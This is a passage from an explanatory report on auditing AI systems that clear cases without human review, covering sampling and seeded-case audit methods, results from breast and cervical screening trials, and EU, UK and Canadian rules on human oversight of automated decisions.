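The hospital can get more out of 900 scans if it has some idea where the errors are. In stratified sampling, it divides the automated cases into groups and draws a separate random sample from each. For instance, 500 of the automated scans might come from one new machine and contain 20 of the 30 errors. The hospital could then audit half of them:

| | Automated scans | Wrong answers | Simple random sample | Stratified sample | Weight of each error in the stratified sample |
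|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New machine | 500 | 20 | 50 scans, 2 errors | 250 scans, 10 errors | 2 |
| Other machines | 8,500 | 10 | 850 scans, 1 error | 650 scans, 0.8 errors | 13.1 |

The stratified sample contains about 11 errors on average, compared with three. The hospital needs to weight these errors because it audited a much larger share of the new machine's scans. An error from the new machine counts as two, since the auditor read one scan in two, while an error from another machine counts as about 13. If the hospital skipped the weights and divided 10.8 errors by 900 scans, it would report an error rate of 1.2 percent, nearly four times the true rate. With the weights, its estimate of the total number of errors is typically off by about 12, down from about 16.

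Risk-weighted sampling gives each scan its own chance of selection. The chance is higher if an error would do more harm or seems more likely, perhaps because the scan's score is just above the threshold or the patient belongs to a group on which the AI has done badly before. An error on a scan with a 1 in 10 chance of selection then counts as ten errors in the estimate. The hospital has to give every scan some chance of selection, or the selective labels problem returns for the scans that have none. Very small chances also cause trouble, because one error on a scan with a 1 in 500 chance counts as 500 errors and dominates the estimate.

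These methods help only as far as the hospital guesses correctly where the errors are. If it had not suspected the new machine, it would have had no reason to group those scans separately. This is a good reason to make a fair part of any audit a plain random sample.

### The auditor's attention

So far we have mostly assumed that the auditor reads perfectly, but no radiologist does. Auditing is also more monotonous than universal review, the task that selective deferral was supposed to improve. One AI answer in 300 is wrong in the audit, compared with one in 100 under universal review, and only 0.9 percent of the audited patients have cancer. The experiments described earlier found that people miss targets more often when they are rare, and *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* found that they also look at fewer of the objects in each image.

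Suppose she catches 60 percent of the errors she sees and wrongly disputes one right answer in 500, as in the earlier comparison with full review. In an audit of 900 scans, she finds on average 1.8 of the three errors and disputes 1.8 right answers. A second opinion on the disputed scans would remove most of the false disputes but would not catch the errors she missed. The hospital would then conclude that the AI makes 18 confident errors a month when it makes 30, and the estimate would fall further if boredom made her miss more.

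An audit takes only a few hours a month, so the hospital can split it into short sessions and assign them to rested reviewers. They tire less than they would under universal review, but the base rate stays the same.

### Seeded cases

Airports have dealt with a similar problem for years. Real bombs and guns are so rare in baggage that screeners could go a whole career without finding out whether they would notice one. Many countries therefore require threat image projection, in which software inserts a stored X-ray image of a weapon into the picture of a real bag and tells the screener afterwards. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that the inserted images make threats appear more often, give screeners feedback and measure their performance. Under European Union rules, screeners at many airports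 who detect too few of these images must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

For a hospital, the equivalent is a seeded case, a scan with a known answer placed in the auditor's list. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such cases improve the detection of real targets. In the first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among L shapes. One in ten ordinary searches contained a T, and the students got no feedback on them. Some students also had 50 extra searches, all with a T and feedback, scattered among 250 ordinary ones. With the extra searches, they found more of the T's in the ordinary ones and did not raise more false alarms.

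A later experiment used an eye tracker and two targets, T and O, and four-fifths of the extra searches contained one of them. Students found 75.6 percent of the real targets, up from 68.0 percent. They looked first at the letters that resembled the more frequent target, but they didn't look at more letters before giving up. The extra searches also helped without feedback, which suggests that the students were mainly responding to a higher apparent base rate. In another version, every extra search contained a T, and the students became no better at finding an O.

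That last result is the main difficulty for hospitals. Seeded cases might help auditors spot the kinds of error the hospital already knows about, but the audit exists largely to find kinds it doesn't know about. Becker and colleagues raise the same doubt about baggage screening, where threats vary too much for anyone to seed them all. They leave open whether varied examples of weapons might make people better at spotting weapons in general.

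The hospital would also find it hard to match the first experiment, in which the scattered searches raised the share of searches with a target from 10 to 25 percent. To raise the share of wrong AI answers in an audit of 900 scans to 25 percent, it would have to seed about 300 errors, but it finds at most a few new ones each month. If it reused old ones, the auditor would soon recognise them.

Inserted images can look unrealistic even when they come from a large library. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 professional screeners rate 600 images from their own airport's system. The screeners judged that 34 percent looked wrong in some way, for example because a gun seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe or lay where no attacker would hide it. The share was 65 percent for loose items in a tray and 8 percent for bags. The airport's screeners detected 88 percent of the inserted threats, but this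 figure may overstate their skill if they had learned to recognize signs of insertion rather than the weapons themselves. A hospital could avoid such flaws by mixing real old scans into its current cases, as Evans and colleagues did in their study of mammograms.

Seeded cases are more clearly useful for measurement. If an auditor catches 30 of 50 seeded errors, the hospital can estimate that she catches about 60 percent of real ones, and divide the number of real errors she finds by 0.6 to estimate the total. This correction is rough, since 30 out of 50 is consistent with a true rate between about 45 and 74 percent, and it underestimates the total if the seeded errors are easier to catch than the real ones. But without such an estimate, the hospital can't tell whether a clean audit reflects a good AI or an inattentive auditor.

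### Mixing the audit into the deferred queue

The hospital could instead place the audit scans in the deferred queue without marking them, so that the radiologist doesn't know which scans the AI was sure about. This is blind mixing:

| | Separate audit | Deferred queue alone | Queue mixed with 300 audit scans | Queue mixed with 900 audit scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scans | 900 | 1,000 | 1,300 | 1,900 |
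| Wrong AI answers per 100 scans | 0.33 | 7 | 5.5 | 3.8 |
| Base rate of cancer | 0.9% | 12% | 9.4% | 6.7% |

Audit scans in the mixed queue appear among scans that are often abnormal, so the radiologist has more reason to look at them closely. She also sees some routine cases again. If the hospital later tells her which scans were audits and what the correct diagnoses were, she can also correct her understanding of the AI.

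The drawback is that the radiologist now reads deferred scans alongside easier ones. The threshold formula given earlier can estimate the effect, assuming that a missed cancer is 20 times as bad as a needless recall, d′ is 2 for all scans and the radiologist adjusts perfectly to each base rate. She would find 56 percent of the cancers in a separate audit and 93 percent in an unmixed deferred queue. In the queue with 900 audit scans, she would find 88 percent of the cancers in both groups. That means finding two or three more cancers among the audit scans but missing about six more among the deferred ones. She would also flag about 185 healthy patients in the audit sample, compared with 28 in a separate audit, and someone would have to check them all. Mixing in 300 scans would cause her to miss fewer deferred cancers than mixing in 900, but the audit would be smaller.

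This calculation treats her skill as fixed. If monotony in a separate audit lowered her d′, the case for mixing would be stronger. It would be weaker if she could recognise the audit scans, which seems likely for many of them, since scans that are clear to the AI tend to be clear to a radiologist too. The hospital would also have to hide the AI's scores and any notice of deferral, because either would reveal which scans were audits. The argument for blind mixing is inferred from experiments on base rates, so a hospital that adopted the practice would need to test it on its own staff.

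### Second readers and later outcomes

Two readers can audit the same scans without seeing each other's answers or the AI's. If each catches 60 percent of the errors and their misses are unrelated, together they catch 84 percent. The overlap between their findings also gives an estimate of the total number of errors, including those both missed. Suppose each finds 22 errors over a year, 13 of them found by both. The second reader caught 13 of the first reader's 22, or 59 percent, so her 22 are probably about 59 percent of all the errors, which puts the total at about 37.

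The estimate will be too low if both readers tend to miss the same subtle errors, which the earlier evidence on shared difficulty makes likely. Double reading also doubles the work without making targets more common. Becker and colleagues call the evidence on double reading inconclusive, since one study found that it reduced the prevalence effect and another found that it didn't.

The most independent check is to track what later happens to the patients. Screening programmes count interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds, and Sánchez's review cites a large Swedish trial that used them to evaluate AI-supported reading. This count doesn't depend on an auditor staying attentive, and it covers all 9,000 patients whose cases were automated, not just a sample. It can also reveal mistakes that an auditor would share with the AI.

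Follow-up can take a year or two, by which time the hospital may have replaced the AI. Some interval cancers also weren't visible when the patient had her scan, so the count includes cases in which neither the AI nor a radiologist made a mistake. An auditor who reads old scans tends to undercount the AI's missed cancers, while follow-up tends to overcount them, so a hospital that does both can estimate a range for the true number. Refused bail and declined payments leave no outcome to follow up, so the operator would have to release some of those defendants or approve some of those payments at random to find out how often the refusals were wrong.

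## Results from programmes that sort cases this way

Breast and cervical screening programmes have used machines to sort cases from hundreds of thousands of women. In the live programmes described here, the machine could clear a patient but could not recall one by itself, so all its confident errors were missed cases of disease. In most of these programmes, a person also looked at the cases the machine classified as safe. This protected patients and let researchers count the machine's mistakes, but it means that few of the results come from strict selective deferral, in which people review only the uncertain cases.

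### One reader or two

In the MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned Swedish women either to the usual reading by two radiologists or to screening in which an AI called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) reports that examinations with a score of 10 went to two radiologists and all others went to one. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious areas on the images.

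Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, followed 105,915 women for two years to count interval cancers:

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

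The numbers of readings come from ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half*. They match the 44 percent cut in reading that the trial's interim results showed, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*.

The fall in interval cancers could be due to chance. The data are consistent with a change between 35 percent fewer and 18 percent more, which just met the trial's requirement to rule out a 20 percent rise. The gain in sensitivity is statistically reliable, but it comes mostly from extra cancers found at screening. The published rates imply that radiologists found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, while interval cancers fell from about 93 to 82. Even if interval cancers had not fallen, sensitivity with AI would have been 78 percent. Without AI, some of the extra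 cancers might have been found at the next screening, or might never have caused harm.

The AI determined only how many people looked at each image. A radiologist still read every low-risk mammogram, so MASAI can't show what happens when nobody reads them. The trial also changed both the number of readers and the marks on suspicious areas, and its results don't separate their effects. Gommers told ScienceBlog that the study "does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI".

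### Images tagged as normal that radiologists still read

A larger German study, PRAIM, came closer to selective deferral, because its AI sorted examinations by confidence. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) analysed 461,818 examinations from 12 sites. The AI was made by Vara, a company that also took part in the research. It tagged 56.7 percent of the examinations as normal and acted as a safety net on the 1.5 percent it rated most suspicious. If a radiologist judged one of these normal, the software displayed an alert, showed the suspicious area and prompted her to reconsider. It gave no assessment of the rest.

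The radiologists chose whether to use the AI's viewing software. An examination belonged to the AI group if at least one of its two readers reported with that software, and to the control group if neither did. Radiologists read the tagged examinations in both groups, which is how the AI's misses came to light:

| Examinations tagged as normal | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
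| Recalled | 1,905 (1.2%) | 1,162 (1.1%) |
| Biopsies | 82 | 86 |
| Cancers | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers per 10,000 | 1.3 | 2.3 |

Radiologists found 20 cancers among the AI group's tagged examinations, compared with about 36 expected at the control group's rate. The difference is close to what chance could produce, and the two groups weren't comparable to begin with. The tag may also have led some radiologists to dismiss a cancer. Eisemann and colleagues suggest that it may exploit automation bias, in the hope of preventing needless recalls. But radiologists in the AI group recalled slightly more of the tagged women, and the shortfall appears only at the biopsy stage, which is hard to explain by a hurried first reading.

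The safety net had a much larger effect. Radiologists in the AI group saw 2,233 alerts and changed their minds on 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues say that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, though the second reader might have flagged some of them. The safety net reverses the order of selective deferral. The radiologist decides first and is prompted to look again when the AI gives a different answer with high confidence, so the safety net catches the radiologist's errors but not the AI's.

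After statistical adjustment, the AI group had 6.7 cancers detected per 1,000 women and the control group had 5.7. The AI group also had slightly fewer recalls. Ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that doesn't always become dangerous, accounted for about 0.6 of the one extra cancer per 1,000. Eisemann and colleagues plan two to three years of follow-up to learn whether finding more of these cancers reduces interval cancers.

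### Radiologists who chose their own queue

The adjustment was necessary because of what Eisemann and colleagues call reading behaviour bias. Radiologists could see the AI's tags in their worklist before they chose which software to use. Some read all the exams tagged normal in the AI's software, which could present them one after another, and then switched to their usual program for the rest. They switched because the usual program could enlarge all four views of the breasts at once, which the AI's software could not do for part of the study, and because suspicious cases were easier to discuss when both readers had marked them in the same program.

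The AI group had a larger share of easy cases, with 59.4 percent of examinations tagged normal, compared with 53.3 percent in the control group. Based on the published counts, without any correction, radiologists detected about 8 percent more cancers per woman in the AI group, and 25 percent more among examinations without a normal tag. If both groups had had the same share of tagged examinations, the overall difference would have been about 23 percent.

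That simple correction ignores differences between radiologists. Eisemann and colleagues estimated how likely each examination was to end up in the AI group, given its readers and its tag, and gave the most weight to examinations that could easily have ended up in either group. They estimated a gain of 17.6 percent, with a confidence interval of 6 to 31 percent. In the raw figures, radiologists recalled 44.5 women per 1,000 in the AI group and 38.4 in the control group, but after weighting, the AI group's rate was the lower of the two. When the researchers tested the method on a sham intervention, they correctly found almost no effect. A randomised trial would still be more convincing, since the method can't correct for reasons to switch that nobody recorded.

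People may use a sorted worklist to set easy cases apart, as these radiologists did. In their separate queue of very easy cases, fewer than three women in 10,000 turned out to have a detectable cancer. In the AI group, the radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on each tagged examination and 30 seconds on each one the AI did not classify. The laboratory experiments on rare targets suggest that people are most likely to miss something in a queue like this.

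### What would have happened without the second look

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the tagged examinations. The gain in detection would have been 16.7 percent instead of 17.6, and recalls would have been 15 percent below the control group's rate.

Most of the gain in these figures comes from something other than leaving the images unread. A programme that kept the safety net and had radiologists read everything would find more cancers than one that kept the safety net and left the images unread. The relevant comparison is between those two designs. In the AI group, reading the tagged examinations led to 1,905 recalls and found 20 cancers, or about 94 needless recalls for each cancer, compared with about 45 in the control group. It would be better not to read these images if a missed cancer is 20 times as bad as a needless recall, as in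 the invented hospital, but better to read them if it is 100 times as bad, not counting the radiologists' time.

In the AI group, mean reading times, which reflect slow cases better than medians do, were 39 seconds for tagged examinations and 67 seconds for the others. Removing the tagged examinations would therefore cut that group's examinations by 59 percent but its reading time by only about 46 percent.

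### Pooled results and the thresholds behind them

Sossavi and colleagues combined 13 studies of AI in breast screening, covering about a million examinations. In five of these studies, the AI did triage, deciding how many people, if any, read each image. Screening with AI triage detected 1.02 times as many cancers as screening without AI, with a margin of error from 0.98 to 1.07, and recalled 11 percent fewer women.

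The agreement on detection is less impressive than it looks because, as Sossavi and colleagues explain, each study set its threshold to preserve the programme's past sensitivity. In one American study, the researchers chose the lowest score given to any radiologist-detected cancer in a validation set, and let the AI clear everything below it. On new examinations, the AI kept 172 of the 173 cancers that radiologists had found for review. A ratio near 1 shows that such a threshold still works on new images from similar patients, but not how the system would perform after a change of scanner or population. The ratio also uses radiologists' past detections as the standard.

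All of the five triage studies except MASAI are also simulations on old records. In the simplest kind, the researchers delete the readings of images that the AI would have cleared and keep the original readings of the rest. The number of cancers found can then only fall or stay the same, because nobody rereads the images. Simulations in which the AI also recalls women by itself can show an increase, but they too reuse the old readings. All the simulations therefore treat a radiologist's accuracy as fixed, as most deferral algorithms do, and can't show whether a shorter queue makes radiologists more attentive.

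MASAI could have shown such an effect, and its interim ratio of 1.20 was the highest of the five. But its radiologists also saw the AI's marks, and they still read every image.

### A trial in which the AI cleared low-risk images alone

AITIC, a trial in Córdoba, Spain, tested a strategy in which nobody reads the low-risk images. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* summarises the results, which Elías-Cabot and colleagues published in March 2026. The trial used the same AI as MASAI, so the two can be compared closely. In MASAI, one radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 7, without any marks, whereas the AI strategy in AITIC reported them as normal without anyone reading them. Under that strategy, two radiologists read examinations scored 8 to 10 with the AI's support.

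The 31,301 women were not left to the AI, however. A copy of the trial's registration, BiotechHunter's *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs*, specifies that two radiologists would also read every examination in the standard way, without AI:

| | Standard reading | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations that nobody reads | 0 | 19,917 |
| Readings by radiologists | 62,602 | 22,768 |
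| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |
| Women recalled | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| False alarms among healthy women | 4.2% | 4.8% |

The AI strategy found more cancers with 64 percent fewer readings, but it increased recalls by about 15 percent in relative terms, exceeding the trial's limit of 5 percent.

More recalls and more cancers could mean only that the readers demanded less evidence, as readers tend to do when disease is more common. Of the 252 cancers that either strategy found, 241 were in the third of examinations that radiologists read under the AI strategy, so the base rate of known cancers there was 2.1 percent, up from 0.8 percent overall. But a lower threshold can't explain the whole gain. Using the same formula as for the Swedish mammogram readers, the standard strategy had a d′ of about 2.5 and the AI strategy about 3.0. If d′ had stayed at 2.5, the extra false alarms would have come with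 about 203 cancers, and the AI strategy found 228. (Some cancers escaped both strategies, so the true values of d′ are lower, but the gap remains.)

The trial measured the whole system, so it can't show how much of this improvement came from more attentive readers. Nearly all of the 30 extra cancers were found on ordinary mammograms, which counts against attention as the main cause. Detection and recall barely changed with digital breast tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional picture from many X-rays. Radiologists had a much shorter queue for both kinds of image, so if that had made them more attentive, tomosynthesis results should have improved too. The AI's marks could have helped more with one kind of image than the other.

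Standard reading found 24 cancers that the AI strategy missed. Fewer than half of these, 11, were in images to which the AI had given a low score, so no radiologist would have seen them if the AI strategy had been the only one in use. Two radiologists read the images containing the other 13, with AI support, but did not act on them.

OncoDaily reports that most of the 11 missed cancers were subtle and that nine were in tomosynthesis. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* gives the reduction in reading for each kind of image. From this one can calculate that the AI missed about ten known cancers per 10,000 unread tomosynthesis examinations and two per 10,000 unread mammograms, which is close to the rate for tagged examinations in PRAIM. The AI may be worse at tomosynthesis, or tomosynthesis may show radiologists subtle cancers that they can't see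 on a mammogram. In the second case, the AI also missed similar cancers on mammograms, but nobody noticed.

Follow-up can't fully settle this because, according to OncoDaily, the paired design does not allow a comparison of interval cancers. If standard reading finds a cancer that the AI cleared, the woman gets treatment, so the cancer can't appear later as an interval cancer. Researchers could still count the interval cancers among the 19,917 women with low scores. The AI and two radiologists would have missed all of these cancers.

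### Cervical slides marked "no further review"

Cervical screening has a longer history of such sorting. A screener looks through a microscope at cells from the cervix, and most slides show nothing abnormal. *The impact of digital imaging in the field of cytopathology* records that American regulators approved a machine as a primary screener of these slides in 1998. A later version of the machine, FocalPoint, ranks slides by how likely they are to contain abnormal cells. It marks up to a quarter of them "no further review", which means a laboratory can report them as negative without anyone looking at them.

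Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues (2011), in *MAVARIC*, tested this machine and a rival in a trial for the British health service, using slides from about 73,000 women in Greater Manchester. Screeners read two-thirds of the slides twice, once by hand and once with a machine's help, and the worse result determined each woman's care. Screeners therefore read these slides by hand even when the machine would have filed them unread.

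The FocalPoint machine marked 21.9 percent of its slides for no further review. The women whose slides it cleared had ten lesions of the kind that doctors treat to prevent cancer, or 3.1 percent of all such lesions found among women whose slides it had ranked. Less than 1 percent would have been missed if the machine had cleared only routine samples, so most of the ten must have come from other women, such as those attending a clinic after an earlier abnormality. A laboratory could therefore reduce the risk of missed lesions considerably by choosing which patients' slides the machine may clear, without changing its threshold.

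Kitchener and colleagues concluded that the category was "very reliable" and would save money, even if staff still quickly checked the cleared slides by hand. They estimated that reading every slide by hand would be the better choice only if the health service were willing to pay about £2,500 for each additional lesion found.

The results were much less favourable for the machines' other function, guiding screeners through the remaining slides. A machine picked out 10 or 22 small areas of each slide, and the screener examined the whole slide only if one of those areas looked abnormal. Screeners worked 60 to 80 percent faster this way, but found 8 percent fewer serious lesions than when they screened by hand. In most of the missed cases, the machine had shown the screener the abnormal cells, but the screener had not recognised them.

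The screeners generally found guided reading more monotonous and preferred to read by hand, so people may not become more alert when a machine directs them to the important parts. However, the machines guided screeners within slides that were still mostly normal, whereas selective deferral is supposed to give reviewers a higher share of abnormal cases. The faster pace could also have caused some of the misses.

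### Rechecks of cleared slides

Kitchener and colleagues describe an earlier evaluation, similar to the audits in the previous section, in which Bulgaresi and colleagues had staff quickly look at 24,503 slides that an earlier version of the machine had marked for no further review. The staff considered 98.6 percent of them negative, and 31 slides, about one in 800, suspicious enough to suggest a possible lesion. From the follow-up of women with doubtful slides, the evaluators estimated that the machine had correctly cleared 99.99 percent of the slides it marked for no further review.

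That estimate is probably too favourable. Only about half of the women asked for a new sample gave one, and staff who took only a quick look may have missed some lesions. In MAVARIC, where screeners read the cleared slides properly, there were ten lesions in roughly 4,600 slides, so about 99.8 percent of the clearances were right. The clinic samples in MAVARIC explain part of the difference, but perhaps not all of it.

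Another study in the same review, by Troni and colleagues, followed women whose first slide was negative, some screened with the machine and some by hand. Of these women, 30,658 returned for another test, and serious lesions were about equally common in both groups. This is reassuring about the machine-assisted system as a whole, but the machine marks at most a quarter of slides for no further review, so a modest excess of lesions among those slides might not show in the overall result.

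Researchers have made similar claims for newer systems in larger studies. In *The artificial intelligence‐assisted cytology diagnostic system in large‐scale cervical cancer screening*, a study of 700,000 women, cytologists confirmed more than 99 percent of the results that an AI had classed as normal. Agreement this high can still leave many errors. If cytologists disagreed with half a percent of 600,000 normal results, 3,000 women would need investigation, and the percentage alone wouldn't show how many of them were ill.

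### Whether anyone measured errors among cases that no person saw

The programmes differ in who looked at the cases that the machine considered safe:

| | Cases the machine considered safe | Who still looked at them | Known disease in them | Share of all known disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | Not cleared by the AI | One radiologist for scores below 10 | Not a test of unread cases | – |
| PRAIM | 56.7% | Two radiologists, some of whom saw the tag | 45 cancers | 1.6% |
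| AITIC | 63.6% | Two radiologists without AI | 11 cancers | 4.4% |
| MAVARIC | 21.9% | Screeners reading by hand | 10 lesions | 3.1% |

Comparing the first and last columns shows that these systems are good at finding cases that are very likely to be safe. In AITIC, the AI cleared 63.6 percent of examinations, and these contained 4.4 percent of the cancers. If it had picked examinations at random, they would have contained about 63.6 percent.

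None of the counts comes from a programme that left the cleared cases unread. Researchers know about the 11 cancers in AITIC because radiologists found them. The table omits cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed, and there are probably many. In MASAI, standard double reading missed about a quarter of the cancers that came to light within two years. This omission matters more to a patient who wants to know how far she can trust a normal result than to a hospital deciding whether to stop reading these images, because reading them would not have found those cancers.

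AITIC and MAVARIC give the best estimates of what a programme would lose, because in both, people read the cleared cases without the AI's help. In PRAIM, some readers knew that the AI considered the image normal, so they may have found fewer of its misses than they would have without knowing this.

A trial that actually left images unread would have trouble detecting the missed cancers from interval cancers alone. At the rate in AITIC, a group of 53,000 women, the size of each group in MASAI, would have about 19 additional missed cancers. If all of them surfaced within two years, interval cancers would rise by about 20 percent, the largest increase MASAI's design allowed and one it barely had the statistical power to rule out. At the rate in PRAIM, there would be five additional missed cancers, too few for a trial of that size to distinguish from chance. Any extra cancers found through the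 AI's marks or alerts would further hide the loss.

A programme that stopped reading the cleared images would also lose the parallel readings that produced these figures, and the figures would gradually go out of date. The manufacturer updated the AI's models three times during PRAIM's 20 months of screening. Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting* quotes Elías-Cabot and colleagues as saying that a programme needs automated image-quality checks and continuous surveillance of the AI's performance before it leaves such a large share of examinations unread. Automated checks might detect a faulty scanner, but the programme would still need the audits or follow-up described earlier to find out how many cancers the AI was clearing.

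## Whether decisions no person saw satisfy a legal duty of human review

Selective deferral spares reviewers the monotony of checking every case, but it leaves most cases unreviewed. Whether this is legal depends on which duty the law imposes. Some rules require a person to take part in each decision. Others require only that someone can oversee the system, for instance by monitoring its results and switching it off. Others allow automated decisions, provided that a person reviews a decision when the affected individual asks. An organisation can meet one of these duties and still breach another.

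A hypothetical benefits office receives 10,000 claims a month. Its AI grants 6,000 without human review and passes the other 4,000 to caseworkers, but never refuses a claim itself. One in 100 of its grants is wrong, so it makes 60 mistaken decisions a month that no person sees.

### The EU's prohibition and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, the EU's Court of Justice interpreted this right as a prohibition in principle, so it binds the decision-maker even if the person affected does not object.

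Article 22 makes exceptions when the decision is necessary for a contract, when the person explicitly consents, or when a law authorises the decision and protects the person's rights. The office would probably need an authorising law, since a benefit isn't a contract and a claimant who needs the money for rent is hardly free to refuse consent. According to the ruling, such a law must give the claimant at least the right to obtain human intervention, to put her case and to challenge the decision. Article 22 therefore requires human participation in each decision by default and allows review on request instead only under the exceptions. It sets stricter conditions for decisions that use health data, as decisions on many disability claims do.

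Article 22 seems to cover grants as well as refusals, because its wording is "legal effects", not "adverse legal effects", and a grant creates a legal entitlement to money. Some doubt remains because the GDPR's own example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, interprets the article as covering both the granting and the refusal of credit. Binns and Veale (2021), in *Is That Your Final Decision?*, leave open the related question of whether a decision's significance depends on the effects it could have had or only on those it did have. This question matters less than usual in this office, because the worst the AI can do to a claim is grant it wrongly or leave it waiting for a caseworker.

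The fact that caseworkers decide the other 4,000 claims doesn't obviously help either. Binns and Veale warn that a process can have adequate human input in general and still automate the decisions for some people. Hildebrandt explains in her Jotwell review of their article that this human input doesn't protect those people. Since Article 22 gives the right to each individual, careful work on one claimant's file seems unlikely to satisfy the duty to another claimant whose file nobody opened.

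The SCHUFA ruling also casts doubt on whether human review of some deferred claims satisfies the duty. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated a score for a woman's ability to repay, and a lender then refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that its business partners made the decisions. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew "strongly" on it, because companies could otherwise get around Article 22 by describing the score as mere preparation. The German court had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases.

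By the same reasoning, if caseworkers nearly always adopt the AI's provisional answer on deferred claims, the AI may be deciding those too. The court has not settled whether this applies when the same organisation runs the AI and makes the decision. It was partly concerned that a lender couldn't explain a score calculated by someone else, whereas the benefits office runs its own system. A high rate of agreement is also ambiguous, as it was for the radiologist.

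The European Commission has proposed moving Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions, according to EDRi (2026), a European digital rights group. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that a draft from the Council, where member states' governments negotiate, appeared to drop that proposal.

### The UK's permission with safeguards

On 5 February 2026, the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 in British law with Articles 22A to 22D, which generally allow significant automated decisions if the organisation provides safeguards. It must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The old approach still largely applies to decisions that use health data or other sensitive data. For these, the organisation needs either explicit consent, or a reason of substantial public interest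 together with a law that requires or authorises the decision.

A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The 6,000 grants clearly meet that test. They are also significant decisions, because the Act covers any legal effect. Its separate rules for the police cover only "adverse" effects, which suggests that Parliament deliberately left that word out of the general rules. The benefits office therefore owes the safeguards even to claimants who got what they asked for.

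It is less clear what makes human involvement meaningful. The Act says only that the extent of profiling is relevant and lets ministers define particular cases by regulation. *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (Erskine-Fox, 2026) reports that the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, opened a consultation on new guidance in March. *Humans in the lead* (LOTI, 2026), a report for London councils, says that review must be timely, competent and more than a token gesture.

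In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) find that the Act creates the same incentive Green described, because inserting a person may remove the duty to provide safeguards. They examine a design that withholds uncertain predictions but still sends every case to a person, and warn that reviewers may rubber-stamp the confident predictions. Openly automating the cases with confident predictions at least triggers the safeguards. Under the Act, a claimant can demand human intervention if the AI pays her within seconds, but not if a caseworker refuses her after a brief but "meaningful" look, although benefits law may give her a separate appeal.

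Equality law applies to the deferral threshold as well as to the decisions. If the AI defers more claims from an ethnic group that was rare in its training data, these claimants wait for a caseworker while others get their money at once. Sargeant and colleagues argue that a neutral threshold with this effect can be indirect discrimination unless the organisation justifies it. The organisation would have to show that its rule reduces wrong decisions and that less discriminatory options, such as better calibration for the group, would not be enough. A public body must also check for this problem in advance. The Court of Appeal held, without requiring proof of bias, that South Wales Police had breached its equality duty by failing to investigate whether its facial recognition software was biased.

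The office might argue that its threshold merely sorts claims. The Home Office made a similar argument about a tool that sorted visa applications. According to Palmiotto's *When is a decision automated?*, it described the tool as "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". In 2020, before a court could hear the case, the Home Office agreed to stop using the tool, so no judge ruled on the argument.

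### Oversight of the system under the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for automation bias, override its output and stop it. The Act counts AI that assesses eligibility for essential public benefits as high-risk.

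The EU AI Act's general duty of human oversight doesn't require anyone to look at each claim. The Act does require individual checks for remote biometric identification. With some exceptions, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. That rule would be unnecessary if the general duty already required people to check every output. The benefits office could probably comply by giving a trained manager the means to track the error rate, raise the threshold and suspend automatic grants. The manager would also need audits of those grants.

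Meeting Article 14 does not make the grants lawful under Article 22. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) says the two articles have a similar goal and notes the view that qualified oversight could satisfy both. That could be true of an overseer who intervenes in individual claims, but a manager who watches monthly error rates takes no part in deciding any claim.

The office also has longer to comply with Article 14 than the original Act allowed. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* (2026) reports that member states' representatives confirmed amendments to the Act in May. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) says the amendments took effect on 27 July and postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as this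 one. Article 22 of the GDPR already applies.

### Canada's impact levels

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which binds most federal departments, requires more human involvement when the stakes are higher. Under its 2023 text, systems at the lower two of four impact levels may decide without direct human involvement, but a person must make the final decision at the higher two, where the effects are often hard to reverse.

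A questionnaire sets the level for the whole system. It has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. If the benefits system scored at level III, a caseworker would have to decide all 10,000 claims, including the 6,000 about which the AI is confident. At level II, no claim would need a caseworker. The Directive does not exempt individual cases because the AI is confident about them, so selective deferral complies only at the lower levels, where the law would allow full automation anyway.

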